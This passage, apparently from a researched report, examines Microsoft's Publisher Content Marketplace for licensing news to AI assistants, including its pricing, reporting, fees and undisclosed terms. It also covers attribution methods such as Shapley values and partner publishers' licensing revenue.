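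Suppose the builder sells its assistant for $20 a month, and a typical customer asks a thousand questions in that time. If every question is like the football score, the builder owes publishers 50 cents. If just 50 of the thousand depend on sources like the bridge investigation, it owes a little over $40, twice what the customer pays. Those 50 answers may well be worth the money to the customer, but the builder still receives only the fixed $20.

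This is the conflict Kolar described. Payment should reflect value, but buyers need enough consistency to predict their bills. A single price would make bills predictable, but it tends to drive away both the least valuable uses and the best articles. At one cent per answer, the builder would pay $10 a month whatever its customers asked. Because a cent is ten times what the football score adds, the builder would take scores from a free site. The paper would earn one cent for an article worth 80 cents under the other rule, and might keep it out of the marketplace.

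A compromise might use a few price bands or cap each buyer's monthly bill. Bands would make costs easier to predict, but someone would have to decide which band each article belongs in. A cap would limit what the buyer pays, but the publisher would go unpaid for uses beyond it. Kolar said only that "some simplicity has to come in" and did not commit Microsoft to either method.

Another difficulty is that a buyer can show an article's value only after using it, but wants to know the price beforehand. Microsoft can accept this in Copilot, where it can run experiments and adjust payments later, but a small developer with a few thousand dollars to spend probably can't. In practice, the developer would have to pay a rate based on how similar articles had performed, and that rate would depend on how Microsoft measures value. In late October, Pachal still considered measurement an open question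 for the whole market.

Microsoft's announcement uses the phrase "delivered value", which seems to mean much the same as Kolar's "demonstrated value", but Axios describes PCM as compensating publishers for citations. If Copilot cites four reports of the bridge closure when any one would have been enough, all four papers earn something under a citation rule, but each earns very little under a strict value rule because the answer would be no worse without its report. Citations are easier to count and check, so a working formula could well include them, but not every link in an answer will necessarily earn a payment.

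Microsoft's announcement promises publishers control over terms, but that does not necessarily include control over price. Kolar said Microsoft was still testing the pricing model with publishers. Under the plan Microsoft has described, a publisher can be sure of agreeing the price itself only when it brings its own licence. Otherwise it might set a rate, choose from a range, or accept the price a formula produces. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, argues that buyers set the price across the market for AI answers. A publisher that can refuse particular uses still has some influence, because it can withhold articles that nobody else can supply.

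Microsoft hasn't said who sends publishers their money. It may collect payments from buyers and pass them on, as many online marketplaces do. Microsoft's terms for Web IQ, by contrast, make the customer responsible for any fees due to news publishers for material from the open web, and for dealing with publishers' enquiries. A publisher would reasonably prefer a single payment from Microsoft to chasing hundreds of developers for a few dollars each.

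### What the reports tell publishers

Microsoft says that PCM's usage-based reporting will help publishers understand how buyers have valued their content and where it could be worth more. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft launches Publisher Content Marketplace for AI licensing* takes this to mean that publishers can see where their content creates the most value. Kolar's reason for the reports was that publishers want to learn what they should do differently. Microsoft has not released a sample report.

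Two other Microsoft services show what kinds of information the company can collect. Web IQ's customers must tell Microsoft, within 15 minutes of each response, which results their application used and which citations the user then acted on. Failing to do so is a material breach of contract unless Microsoft has granted a waiver. Clarity, Microsoft's free tool for website owners, has reports on pages cited in AI answers. According to Microsoft, these include the queries AI systems used to find a page and the page's "share of authority" relative to other sources. A similar report from PCM would give a publisher much more information than a monthly total.

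Suppose the local paper receives a usage report for October, again with invented figures. AI assistants used its notice of the bridge closure in 6,000 answers, nearly always alongside other sources. They used its investigation in 300 answers, and it was the only source in 250 of them. The notice accounts for most of the use, but buyers can't easily replace the investigation. The paper could charge more for the investigation, restrict it to buyers who pay well, or pay to digitise its old coverage of the bridge.

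The paper would still be guessing about the price, because a record of completed uses doesn't show the sales it missed. If ten buyers rejected the investigation as too expensive, the paper needs to know that before it raises the price again. It would also benefit from knowing how often the system retrieved an article without using it, and what competing articles earned. Competitors might object to sharing their earnings, but Microsoft could publish averages by subject.

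Privacy also limits what the reports can include. The question that led an assistant to the investigation may have come from an employee whose company is secretly planning to bid for the repair work. Microsoft says some Web IQ customers in regulated industries can have it keep no log of their queries. If PCM's buyers get the same protection, publishers may learn that a company used an article but not what it wanted to find out. Reports on workplace assistants would then be less informative than those on consumer ones, even though workplaces may be willing to pay more for specialist material.

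### Microsoft's fee

Frank told Axios in April that Microsoft plans to charge a technology fee for access to its services, and that it will keep the fee low and take no share of the transactions. Axios does not report the amount or whether buyers, sellers or both would pay it.

The form of the fee would matter most to small publishers. If sellers paid a fixed $50 a month, a magazine that earned $10,000 a month from PCM would lose little of that income, but a local paper that earned $60 would lose most of it. A 10 per cent commission would cost the magazine $1,000 and the paper $6. Charging no commission therefore helps publishers with high sales, but helps the others only if the fee is very small, rises with use, or is charged to buyers.

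Frank also said that Microsoft has no "conflicting interests about operating as a platform", because it succeeds when its customers do. Microsoft takes no commission, which does give it less reason to steer buyers towards expensive articles. But it is designing the pricing formula and also buys articles for Copilot, so it pays more when the formula values them more highly. It might still set fair prices, since publishers can leave and a marketplace without good articles would be of little use to Copilot. Publishers would find this conflict of interest easier to accept if they could check the calculation.

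### Terms that Microsoft has not published

Microsoft has never published a PCM contract, either the standard one or those it negotiated for the pilot. It also hasn't published the price formula, any rates or minimum payment, the payment schedule, or the size of its technology fee, so outsiders can't work out what the local paper would earn from its bridge investigation. By contrast, Web IQ's price per thousand calls and the rules for its customers are public. Some secrecy is normal in a pilot, particularly when each publisher has negotiated its own terms.

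Several less obvious terms are also missing, including whether a publisher can refuse a particular buyer, how much notice it must give before leaving, and whether an independent auditor can inspect the records behind its payments. The right to an audit is especially important because Microsoft, or a buyer reporting to Microsoft, does the counting.

The public documents also don't specify who pays when something goes wrong. If the local paper forgets to remove the freelancer's photograph, the freelancer may have a claim against the paper, Microsoft and every buyer that displayed it. If Copilot draws on the investigation but names the wrong engineer as responsible for the failed inspection, that engineer may blame the paper linked beside the answer. Web IQ's customers have to defend Microsoft against claims that their applications infringe someone's copyright. A similar clause for sellers in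 PCM could cost a small publisher far more than it would earn there.

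## What Microsoft tested in Copilot, and how an article's value can be measured

To pay publishers for delivered value, Microsoft has to measure how much a licensed article improved an answer. It ran experiments on this during the pilot but released only a general description of the results. It has not published the method PCM uses to value an article.

### The Copilot experiments

Microsoft grounded selected answers in licensed articles in both the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and tested its assumptions before adding more publishers. In February it reported that premium content "meaningfully improves response quality". Kolar told Digiday that Copilot did markedly better on session success, clicks and citations with premium content than without it.

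Neither executive gave a figure, so "marked" could describe a rise of 3 per cent or 30. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how many questions and users the experiments covered, and how Microsoft chose them. If it picked questions about drug interactions, where a specialist reference work clearly helps, the result is weak evidence about the questions people ask on an ordinary day. The baseline matters just as much, because almost any decent article would improve on an answer written without sources, but a buyer needs to know whether the licensed article produces a better answer than the best free page.

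All three measures have weaknesses. Citations tend to rise when a system has more articles to cite, whether or not the answers improve. Kolar did not specify which clicks Microsoft counted or define session success. Someone who stops asking about the bridge after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Microsoft has published the sample, comparison and effect size for a Copilot test before. In a summary of its laboratory experiments on Copilot, Microsoft (2024) described a trial in which 147 people hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork did four office tasks, such as finding information in email. Those with Copilot finished 29 per cent faster, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. The trial did not involve licensed articles.

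The claim about premium content is still plausible, since a paywalled investigation often has no good free substitute. But comparing Copilot with and without licensed articles measures only the articles' combined value, and Microsoft also needs a way to divide that value among publishers.

### How many people Copilot reaches

Publishers will earn little from even a large improvement if few people ask questions that need their work. In July, MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reported that Copilot in Microsoft's Office software "grew 20 million paid users last quarter". The 20 million could be the increase or the new total, so Copilot had at least that many paid users.

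*Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) later reported that the number of customers who pay for Copilot by usage grew by more than 75 per cent in the quarter to the end of September. Without a starting number, the growth rate doesn't show how many of these customers there are. The growth could still help publishers, because when Microsoft charges for a particular task, it has some revenue from that task to share.

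Neither figure includes people who use the free consumer version of Copilot, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for ChatGPT or Gemini, which include many free users.

Publishers would earn more from PCM if an assistant with a larger audience than Copilot's also bought through it. Suppose each of 20 million paid users asked one question a week that drew on licensed articles, and Microsoft paid one cent per answer. All the publishers in PCM would share about $10 million a year, while News Corp alone averages $50 million a year from its deal with OpenAI. The price and the number of questions are invented, and either could be much higher.

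### Citations as a measure of value

The easiest way to judge whether an article contributed to an answer is to check whether the answer cites it. Two companies that sell tools for gaining visibility in AI search measured how often ChatGPT cites the pages it retrieves and got very different results.

AirOps' *The Influence of Retrieval, Fan-out, and Google SERPs on ChatGPT Citations* used 15,000 prompts and found that ChatGPT cites about 15 per cent of the pages it retrieves. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another* (2026), which used 1.4 million prompts, puts the share at about half, or roughly 17 of the 33 pages retrieved for a typical prompt.

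The choice of questions may explain part of the gap. AirOps used equal numbers of eight types of question, such as definitions, instructions and product comparisons, but none was news. The mix of sources also affects the rate. In the Ahrefs data, ChatGPT cited 88 per cent of the pages from general web search, 12 per cent from a separate news channel and 2 per cent from a dedicated Reddit channel. Reddit supplied about two-thirds of all the uncited pages, so including or excluding it greatly changes the overall rate.

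To earn the same amount, publishers paid per citation would need about twice the rate of those paid per page retrieved, based on Ahrefs' overall figure, and more than eight times the rate based on its figure for the news channel.

The low rate for Reddit doesn't prove that ChatGPT learned from the pages it didn't cite. ChatGPT first receives a page's title, address and sometimes a short extract, and uses these to select which pages to open. Ahrefs acknowledges that ChatGPT probably never opened some of the uncited pages.

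A page that the model reads can change the answer even if it isn't cited. Suppose Copilot retrieves four reports about the bridge. The oldest gives the reopening day as Monday, and the three newer ones give it as Thursday. Copilot answers "Thursday" and cites one of the newer reports. The other two helped it reject the wrong day, but their publishers earn nothing under a citation rule.

Citations can also credit pages that don't deserve it. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study of AI search engines in which the cited sources fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences. A payment system based on such citations would often pay for a page that didn't contain the information in the answer.

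Ahrefs found that cited news pages tended to be newer than uncited ones, though the titles of both matched users' questions about equally well. If that pattern holds for near-identical stories, a rival that rewrites the local paper's investigation a week later could get the citation and the payment.

### Removing one source at a time

A more direct test is to remove an article and see how much worse the answer gets. Suppose newspapers A and B have covered the bridge, and someone scores Copilot's answers out of 100 when it has different combinations of their articles.

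| Licensed articles available | Quality of the answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40 |
| A only | 70 |
| B only | 70 |
| Both | 80 |

Removing A from the full set lowers the score from 80 to 70, so A's credit is 10. The same is true of B. Together they receive 20 points of credit, although their articles raised the score by 40. The other 20 points go uncredited because, when one paper is removed, the other's articles still supply them.

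The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this loss. It is the average improvement an article makes when the articles are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. If A is added first, it raises the score from 40 to 70, a gain of 30. If it is added second, it raises the score from 70 to 80, a gain of 10. A's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 20, and B's is the same.

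| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 80 − 70 = 10 | 80 − 70 = 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 | (30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 | 40 |

Shapley's method is the only one that meets all four of these conditions: the credits add up to the whole improvement, sources that contribute equally get equal credit, a source that never contributes gets none, and credits from separate questions can be added together. The last condition is useful for a marketplace that has to turn millions of answers into one monthly payment.

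The removal method is a reasonable guide to how little a buyer could pay one publisher. A buyer that already has B's article loses only 10 points by dropping A's, so it has little reason to pay A for more than 10. But if the buyer applies this reasoning to both papers and both leave, the answer's score falls by 40 points. The method is therefore a poor guide to what the publishers' work is worth to the buyer.

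### When many outlets have the same story

The two methods differ most for ordinary news, which several outlets often report in much the same way. Suppose each outlet has the same facts about the bridge, so any one article raises the score from 40 to 70 and further articles add nothing.

| Outlets with the same facts | Credit to each under removal | Credit to each under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
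| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) uses a similar case to argue against measuring a document's value by removing it. If two useful documents are identical, removing either one alone makes almost no difference, so both appear nearly worthless. A platform that dropped both for that reason would lose everything they had contributed.

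The Shapley value pays more for substitutable news, but ten outlets with the same story would still each get only a tenth of what an exclusive would earn. If a free website has the same facts, the answer scores 70 before the buyer licenses anything, so the paid articles add nothing under either method. The buyer could instead count the free site as a contributor and give it a share of the credit, but it would then have to decide what to do with the site's unclaimed share of the money. How the buyer treats free sources may affect a publisher's income as much as the formula does.

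### Making the calculation affordable

An exact Shapley calculation needs an answer for every combination of sources. Eight sources have 255 combinations, and the 33 pages that ChatGPT retrieves for a typical prompt in the Ahrefs study have more than eight billion. A marketplace using the Shapley value would therefore need a shortcut. Removing one source at a time needs only one extra answer per source.

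Ye and Yoganarasimhan propose grouping similar documents, calculating the value of each group, and dividing it equally among the group's members. They tested this on Amazon reviews for 24 products, with two questions about each product and the eight most relevant reviews for each question. They also tested simpler rules. Splitting the credit equally among the reviews produced values that differed from the Shapley values by more than 150 per cent on average. Weighting each review by how closely it matched the question reduced the error, but it was still above 30 per cent. These errors are a reason to reject the simpler rules only if one accepts the Shapley value as fair.

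*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses a different shortcut. An AI model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources is the sum, across all points, of the highest score any source in the group gets on each point. The Shapley values can then be calculated with simple arithmetic, without generating more answers.

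Suppose one key point is that the bridge will reopen on Thursday, and A's article supports it with a score of 0.9 and B's with 0.6. Both articles provide the first 0.6 of support, so they split that credit equally and get 0.3 each. Only A's article provides the remaining 0.3, so its total is 0.6.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions, each with six candidate sources that two people had checked for relevance. On one set of 100 questions, the sources it ranked highest overlapped closely with those the two people had judged relevant, scoring 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The method used 5.4 per cent of the tokens that the full calculation needed.

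The same paper shows that scoring whole answers can be unreliable. An AI judge gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that meant the same thing to human readers. With a judge that inconsistent, the difference between 70 and 80 in the bridge example could come entirely from wording, and A's payment would depend largely on luck. Scoring each point in an answer separately appears to reduce the problem.

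*MaxShapley* has its own limitation for news, because its formula gives no credit for confirmation. If A already fully supports the reopening date, a second report confirming it doesn't increase the answer's value, although a haulage firm might well pay for the reassurance. The paper suggests adding credit for corroboration in future work.

### A proposal from Microsoft's researchers

The research closest to PCM is the October 2026 working paper by Mobius and colleagues. Eight of its fifteen authors work at Microsoft or Microsoft Research. Mobius and colleagues write that the February announcement "leaves the underlying mechanism open", and they propose one. They describe their data as coming from a deployed prototype, but they do not identify the prototype as PCM or present their payment rules as Microsoft's.

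Under the proposal, the marketplace pays for facts and comments instead of articles. An AI model splits each article into short statements, such as "inspectors found two cracked beams", and matches equivalent statements across publishers. The resulting index lists who published each statement and when. When an assistant uses a statement in an answer, the marketplace looks up the list and divides the payment.

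For their test, the researchers used questions about the war between the United States and Iran that people had asked a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026. The system produced 1,974 answers with at least one citation, drawing on articles from 1,375 publishers. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each cited statement. The average was 35.1 for news facts and 5.6 for commentary. About a tenth of the cited news facts came from a single publisher, compared with about half of the commentary.

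The researchers compared three ways to divide the money. One splits the payment for a statement equally among everyone who published it, and another gives it all to whoever published it first. The third treats an incomplete answer as worthless, which favours publishers with information nobody else has. For the comparison, the researchers classed 137 publishers with large newsgathering operations as premium, labelled "established outlets" in the table.

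| Result | Equal split | First to publish | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established outlets' share of the money | 42% | 46–50% | 50% |
| Ten highest-paid publishers' share | 23% | 35% | 33% |
| Contributing publishers that earn nothing | 0% | 35% | 12% |

All three are Shapley values, calculated from different definitions of what a group of publishers is worth. If A broke the story of the cracked beams and B repeated it, B has some value to a buyer that wants the fact from any source, and none to a buyer that wants to reward the discovery. The Shapley value can divide an agreed total consistently, but someone at Microsoft still has to decide what the total should measure.

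Under an equal split, outlets that copy a scoop reduce the payment to the newspaper that found it. One established outlet in the test received 0.62 per cent of the money under an equal split and 4.70 per cent when the first outlet to publish received the whole payment. But paying only the first outlet would leave more than a third of contributing publishers with nothing, and they would have little reason to join a marketplace that used this rule.

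Publishing first does not prove that an outlet did the reporting. It may have copied the story from a source outside the index, or finished an hour before a rival working independently on the same story. Publication times are also unreliable. Only a third of the pages from established outlets had an exact one. One specialised website rose from 95th place to 4th under the first-to-publish rule, and the researchers suspect its timestamps were the reason. If Microsoft adopted this rule, some publishers would be tempted to backdate their articles.

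The most important result for PCM is that an article's measured value depends on where the system looks for duplicates. When the researchers considered only the articles retrieved for each question, 86 per cent of cited statements appeared to have only one publisher as a source, and all three rules paid established outlets almost the same share, about 54 per cent. The rules gave different results only when the researchers checked the whole index. If a search system returns only one report of the bridge closure, that report looks irreplaceable even if twenty other papers have the same facts.

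The methods of Patel and colleagues and of Ye and Yoganarasimhan divide credit only among the sources retrieved for a question, so they don't account for free pages that would have done just as well but weren't retrieved. Microsoft's own comparison of Copilot with and without licensed articles could have the same problem if the version without them failed to find such pages.

With a complete index, the local paper could earn money from an answer under an equal split even though the assistant never retrieved its article. That may be fair to the paper, but a buyer might object to paying for an article it didn't use. PCM would also have to decide what to do about publishers in the index that had never joined.

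The percentages probably won't carry over to other subjects, because hundreds of outlets covered the war at the same time, whereas a bridge inspection may be covered by only one local paper. The gain for established outlets under the first-to-publish rule went entirely to American ones, while the share of those elsewhere fell slightly. The study divides a fixed pot of money without estimating its size, so it can't predict what any publisher would earn.

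### Whether publishers can check the result

Researchers disagree about how much of a payment method to disclose. Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that secrecy about how AI systems choose their sources makes it harder for publishers to tailor articles to the formula. Mobius and colleagues want publishers to be able to inspect the statements credited to them, the times of publication and the other outlets on each list.

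Publishers have good reason to prefer an open index, since Microsoft is also a buyer. With an open index, the local paper could see that Microsoft had credited its inspection findings to a rival, and could present its original article to correct the mistake. If Microsoft calculated the payment by rerunning answers in private, the paper would see only that its payment was smaller.

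## What the publishers sell and what they have earned

Two of the publishers that helped Microsoft design PCM, People Inc. and USA TODAY Co., publish quarterly results. Both report growing income from AI licences, but they combine it with other revenue, so the results don't show how much came from Microsoft.

### The seven named partners

Microsoft has not disclosed which articles each partner supplies to Copilot. The table lists what each partner publishes and examples of its other dealings with AI companies.

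| Partner | What it publishes | Other dealings with AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | News reports, photographs and video for other news organisations | Signed with OpenAI |
| Business Insider | Business and technology news | Its owner, Axel Springer, signed with OpenAI |
| Condé Nast | Magazines including Vogue, The New Yorker and Wired | Signed with OpenAI and Meta |
| Hearst Magazines | Magazines including Cosmopolitan and Good Housekeeping | Signed with OpenAI |
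| People Inc. | More than 40 brands, including People, Allrecipes and Investopedia | Signed with OpenAI and Meta |
| USA TODAY Co. | USA TODAY and local newspapers across the United States | Signed with Meta; suing OpenAI |
| Vox Media | In February 2026, New York magazine, podcasts and websites such as The Verge | Signed with OpenAI |

Three of the seven are magazine groups, and much of what they publish helps people with practical tasks such as buying a pushchair or cooking dinner. That suits Microsoft, whose announcement gives "a considered purchase" as a case where an assistant needs trusted sources.

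Some of this material is much easier to replace than the rest. Hundreds of free websites have a pancake recipe, but testing a product means buying or borrowing it and trying it out. Barry Diller, the chairman of People Inc.'s parent company, told investors in November 2025 that People Inc. tests 16,000 products a year, according to the transcript in Fintool's *IAC* (2025).

The Associated Press sells reports that, unlike articles behind a strict paywall, may already be free online. Newspapers pay to reprint them, and some put them on free pages that search engines can find. A buyer may still value the AP for its speed and for supplying news from many places through a single source.

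Vox Media may no longer own everything it could offer in February. In May, Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that James Murdoch, a son of News Corp's founder, was in advanced talks to buy New York magazine and Vox Media's podcast division. Versant Media Group, which had recently split from Comcast, was also interested in the podcasts. If the magazine has since been sold, Microsoft needs either the new owner's agreement or a contract that transferred with the magazine.

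Since joining PCM, Condé Nast has also signed a multi-year licence with Meta, according to Davies, who cites two unnamed people and gives no price. They said Roger Lynch, then chief executive, disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people.

David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support the shopping features of Meta's AI. Meta had just brought Muse, its personal assistant, to Britain, with Marks & Spencer and ASOS among its retail partners. Vogue's articles would clearly be useful in an assistant that helps people buy clothes. Microsoft is also preparing for AI-driven shopping, so the same articles could be valuable for Copilot.

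### People Inc.'s agreement with Microsoft

People Inc. disclosed that it was part of PCM on 4 November 2025, three months before Microsoft's announcement. Its parent company, then called IAC, has since renamed itself People Incorporated. Neil Vogel, People Inc.'s chief executive, told investors that the company's staff were "physically in the room with Microsoft" helping to develop the marketplace.

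Vogel called PCM "à la carte" and People Inc.'s flat-fee agreement with OpenAI "all-you-can-eat". He said People Inc. was "very happy in either model", as long as AI companies respected and paid for the content.

People Inc. can wait to see whether Copilot's usage-based payments amount to much, because its flat fees from OpenAI and Meta bring in a predictable income even if Copilot hardly uses its articles. An independent local paper with no flat-fee deal would depend entirely on usage-based payments, and might spend money preparing its articles for PCM months before it earned anything.

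Flat-fee deals also reduce the number of potential buyers in PCM. Meta already has flat-fee access to People Inc.'s content, so it has no reason to pay again each time its assistant uses a recipe. The companies most likely to pay People Inc. per use are those without their own licence, which will often be smaller.

### What People Inc.'s licensing revenue includes

People Inc.'s licensing revenue rose 49 per cent to $52.7 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). That implies an increase of about $17.3 million, from about $35.4 million a year earlier. Total digital revenue grew by only $5.3 million, to $288.5 million, so revenue from the rest of the digital business fell by about $12 million.

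The company needed the money. Visits to its 19 main websites fell 26 per cent in a year, from 2.17 billion to 1.61 billion. It blamed the fall mainly on AI search and similar services. Digital advertising fell 8 per cent, and the company was cutting 195 jobs.

But the company reports the $52.7 million as "licensing and other" income, not AI income. The category includes payments from Apple News+, Apple's subscription news service, and from other companies that republish the company's articles. Tobitt (2026), in *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*, also lists short videos for Netflix and licensed products. IAC (2026) named Microsoft as an AI partner in its results for the last quarter of 2025, but did not name it among the main reasons for that quarter's licensing growth.

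| Quarter | Licensing and other revenue | Named contributors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $43.8 million, up 36% | Apple News+, syndication partners and Meta | IAC |
| January to March 2026 | $40.7 million, up 26% | Meta, Apple News+ and syndication partners | Digiday |
| April to June 2026 | Up 23% | AI deals, Netflix content and products | Tobitt |
| July to September 2026 | $52.7 million, up 49% | Meta and Apple News | Davies |

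These quarters may not be strictly comparable. IAC originally reported digital revenue of $269.0 million for the third quarter of 2025 but listed $283.2 million for the same quarter in its 2026 results, so it appears to have changed what it counts.

The size of Meta's licences may explain why it appears repeatedly in the table, while Microsoft's absence is harder to interpret. Davies cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's three-year licence with News Corp is worth up to $50 million a year, or $12.5 million a quarter. A licence of that size would account for most of the $17.3 million increase at People Inc., but the price of People Inc.'s own licence isn't public and could be much lower.

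Microsoft's payments through PCM were probably small. A company that had told investors about the new marketplace would have had good reason to mention large payments from it, and a pilot covering a limited set of Copilot answers would take time to produce much revenue. The lack of any such mention isn't proof, since Microsoft could have paid several million dollars without being one of the main causes of growth. Even a figure for all of Microsoft's payments wouldn't show how much came through PCM, because publishers can also earn money from MSN.

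### Blocking bots and supplying clean text

People Inc. can only sell access to articles that AI companies can't take for free. Jon Roberts, its chief innovation officer, told Pachal that tens of thousands of distinct bots try to copy its pages every day, and the company blocks all but 38 of them.

Vogel says the blocking has helped People Inc. find buyers. In May 2026, he told investors that since it began, the publisher had had "very productive discussions" with many companies, some of them unexpected. AI companies' search for new material may also have helped. Vogel argued that they had already crawled the existing sources and now valued publishers that produced new information.

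Google was the "notable exception". Vogel would like to keep People Inc.'s articles out of Google's AI answers, but he told investors in August that doing so would also remove them from Google's search results. Google still supplied about 21 per cent of the traffic to People Inc.'s main brands, down from roughly two-thirds at the peak. In July Vogel had said that blocking Google entirely was "100% on the table", but in August the remaining traffic was still too valuable to give up.

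The company is also changing how approved customers receive its articles. It first let some partners crawl its web pages, then moved to putting articles in Amazon's cloud storage, which made it easier to send updates and withdraw material. It is now developing custom interfaces through which an AI agent can request an article directly, according to *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

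An agent using such an interface receives the article in Markdown, a simple text format, along with details such as the author and publication date, which Roberts calls "trust signals". An ordinary web page also contains menus, advertisements and layout code, and Roberts estimates that 90 per cent of the page is junk to an agent. By that estimate, an agent has to process ten times as much material as it needs, and its developer pays for the extra computing.

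Clean text could therefore be worth paying for even when a messier copy is free. People Inc. might use the interfaces to supply PCM, or to sell to AI builders without Microsoft. Abu-Fadel's article gives no buyers, prices or timetable, and Roberts described the work as unfinished, so the interfaces can't have produced any of the licensing revenue in the table.

### USA TODAY Co.

USA TODAY Co., then called Gannett, told investors in autumn 2025 that it was a partner in Microsoft's marketplace, according to Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). On 30 April 2026, the company reported "notable" revenue from AI licences for the first time. Digiday links this to deals that Meta signed with publishers in December, and reports that neither USA TODAY Co. nor People Inc. gave a separate figure for AI licensing.

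The closest available figure is for "other" digital revenue, which rose 125.6 per cent to $33.75 million in the first quarter. It includes AI licences, but also syndication and the commissions the company earns when readers buy products through its links. This category grew by about $18.8 million while total digital revenue grew by about $13 million, to $261.9 million, so the rest of the company's digital revenue must have fallen by nearly $6 million.

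Executives warned investors that AI revenue would be "lumpy or unpredictable" in the short term, and Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, said the first quarter's contribution had been particularly strong. Both fixed-fee and usage-based licences could make revenue uneven. A company may record a large part of a fixed fee in one quarter, and income from a usage-based deal varies with the number of questions people ask.

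The third quarter was much weaker. Total revenue fell 7.4 per cent to $519.2 million and digital revenue fell 5.1 per cent to $249.3 million, according to Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* (2026). Michael Reed, the chief executive, cited inflation and changes in how people search. The company began a programme to cut annual costs by $100 million, although its net loss narrowed from $39.2 million to $4.6 million.

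AI licensing would have to grow considerably to make up for this. Quarterly revenue fell by about $41 million, more than the entire "other" digital category brought in during the strong first quarter. That category includes AI income, an unknown part of which comes from PCM. Daniel Kurnos, an analyst at The Benchmark Company, said in May that it was "just too early to know" whether licensing would develop as the two publishers hoped.

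USA TODAY Co. has material that should suit grounding. Reed expects current reporting to become more valuable to AI companies than the company's archive, and its local newspapers report new facts every day. But few people outside a town ask about its news, so the company would need Copilot to answer a great many local questions to earn a substantial amount from payments based on use.

The company has joined PCM and has also sued OpenAI for allegedly copying its content without payment or permission, according to Tobitt's November list of AI deals and lawsuits.

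### Nine's agreement in Australia

Nine Entertainment's July 2026 agreement, for an undisclosed price, lets Copilot show headlines, snippets and summaries that direct users to Nine's websites. It covers The Sydney Morning Herald, The Age, The Australian Financial Review, Brisbane Times and WAtoday, according to AdNews.

Tory Maguire, who runs Nine's publishing business, presented the arrangement as a way to gain readers as well as revenue. A link can bring in readers only if the AI's answer leaves something out. Without figures for payments and clicks, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the licence makes up for the people who read only the summary.

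The agreement is for grounding. Jane Livesey, Microsoft's president in Australia and New Zealand, said it would "ground responses from Microsoft Copilot in trusted mastheads". Neither she nor Nine's executives mentioned training in their published statements, so these don't show whether the contract explicitly forbids it.

Nor did they mention PCM. Microsoft may have used the marketplace's technology to deliver the articles, and the purpose is much the same as in the American pilot. But the announcement describes a deal between two companies and does not indicate that other AI builders can buy Nine's articles through Microsoft. The plans for expansion abroad that Kolar discussed in February concerned Europe. Nine probably has a direct licence with Microsoft, and any connection to PCM is undisclosed.

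Tobitt describes the agreement as Microsoft's first for news content in the Asia-Pacific region. Microsoft had announced the marketplace five months earlier to avoid separate contracts with every publisher, but it was apparently still negotiating them for important local sources. A separate contract may have been the quickest way to get Australian news into Copilot, since the standard contract was unfinished in February and Microsoft had designed PCM with American publishers.

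Nine's chief executive, Matt Stanton, said in February that the publisher had licensed content to two Australian companies for their own AI systems. If those companies used Microsoft's tools, PCM's bring-your-own-license option could deliver Nine's articles to them under the existing contracts.

### Access for smaller publishers

Microsoft says PCM will support "publishers of all sizes", including specialised and independent ones. None of the seven named partners is a small independent publisher. Local journalism can enter PCM through USA TODAY Co., but an independent local paper would have to join on its own.

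Small publishers may already be among the participants Microsoft hasn't named. Starting with large groups was also practical while Microsoft negotiated each contract separately, because one agreement with People Inc. gave it access to dozens of brands. The promise to small publishers depends on the standard contract.

The marketplace might not bring a small publisher much income. In the earlier invented example, 20 million Copilot users generated about $10 million a year for all publishers. A local paper whose articles accounted for one in every 10,000 paid uses would receive about $1,000. That could be worthwhile if joining took an afternoon, but it wouldn't pay for someone to check the rights to thirty years of photographs and freelance articles.

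MSN, Microsoft's news portal and the model for PCM's click-to-sign contract, also shows a risk of depending on Microsoft. In August, *MSN removes publishers from platform without notice* (Brooker, 2026) reported complaints from unnamed sources that MSN had dropped publishers without warning. PCM is a separate service and may have different rules, but a small publisher would be wise to check its contract for a notice period before spending money on joining, since it has less power than Condé Nast to negotiate one later.

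More than 30 local newspaper companies, which together own 400 titles, have sued Microsoft and OpenAI over the use of their content in Copilot and ChatGPT, according to Tobitt. Microsoft hasn't said whether a publisher that is suing it could be one of the "values-aligned partners" it wants in PCM.

Publishers Weekly pointed out at the time that the named partners included no book publishers. Their absence matters because, in Microsoft's own example of two medicines that might interact, the best source could well be a pharmacology handbook. A grounding system needs only the relevant passage, so a book's length is not a major obstacle.

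Rights may be a bigger obstacle for book publishers. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, but a book publisher may need each author's permission before it can license a book for AI answers. Microsoft has also started Web IQ's bring-your-own-license service with text that has web addresses, which suits articles better than books. If PCM has the same limit, book publishers would need to put their text online in a form Microsoft's system could use.

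The February announcement does not exclude books, and Kolar wants PCM to include any source useful to an AI agent. Publishers Weekly reported that publishers were beginning to ask for fees that rise with use, which is what PCM promises. For now, they can license their work elsewhere, including through the long-established Copyright Clearance Center and the start-ups Amlet, Cashmere.io and Created by Humans.

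## How Amazon, Google, Cloudflare and others pay publishers

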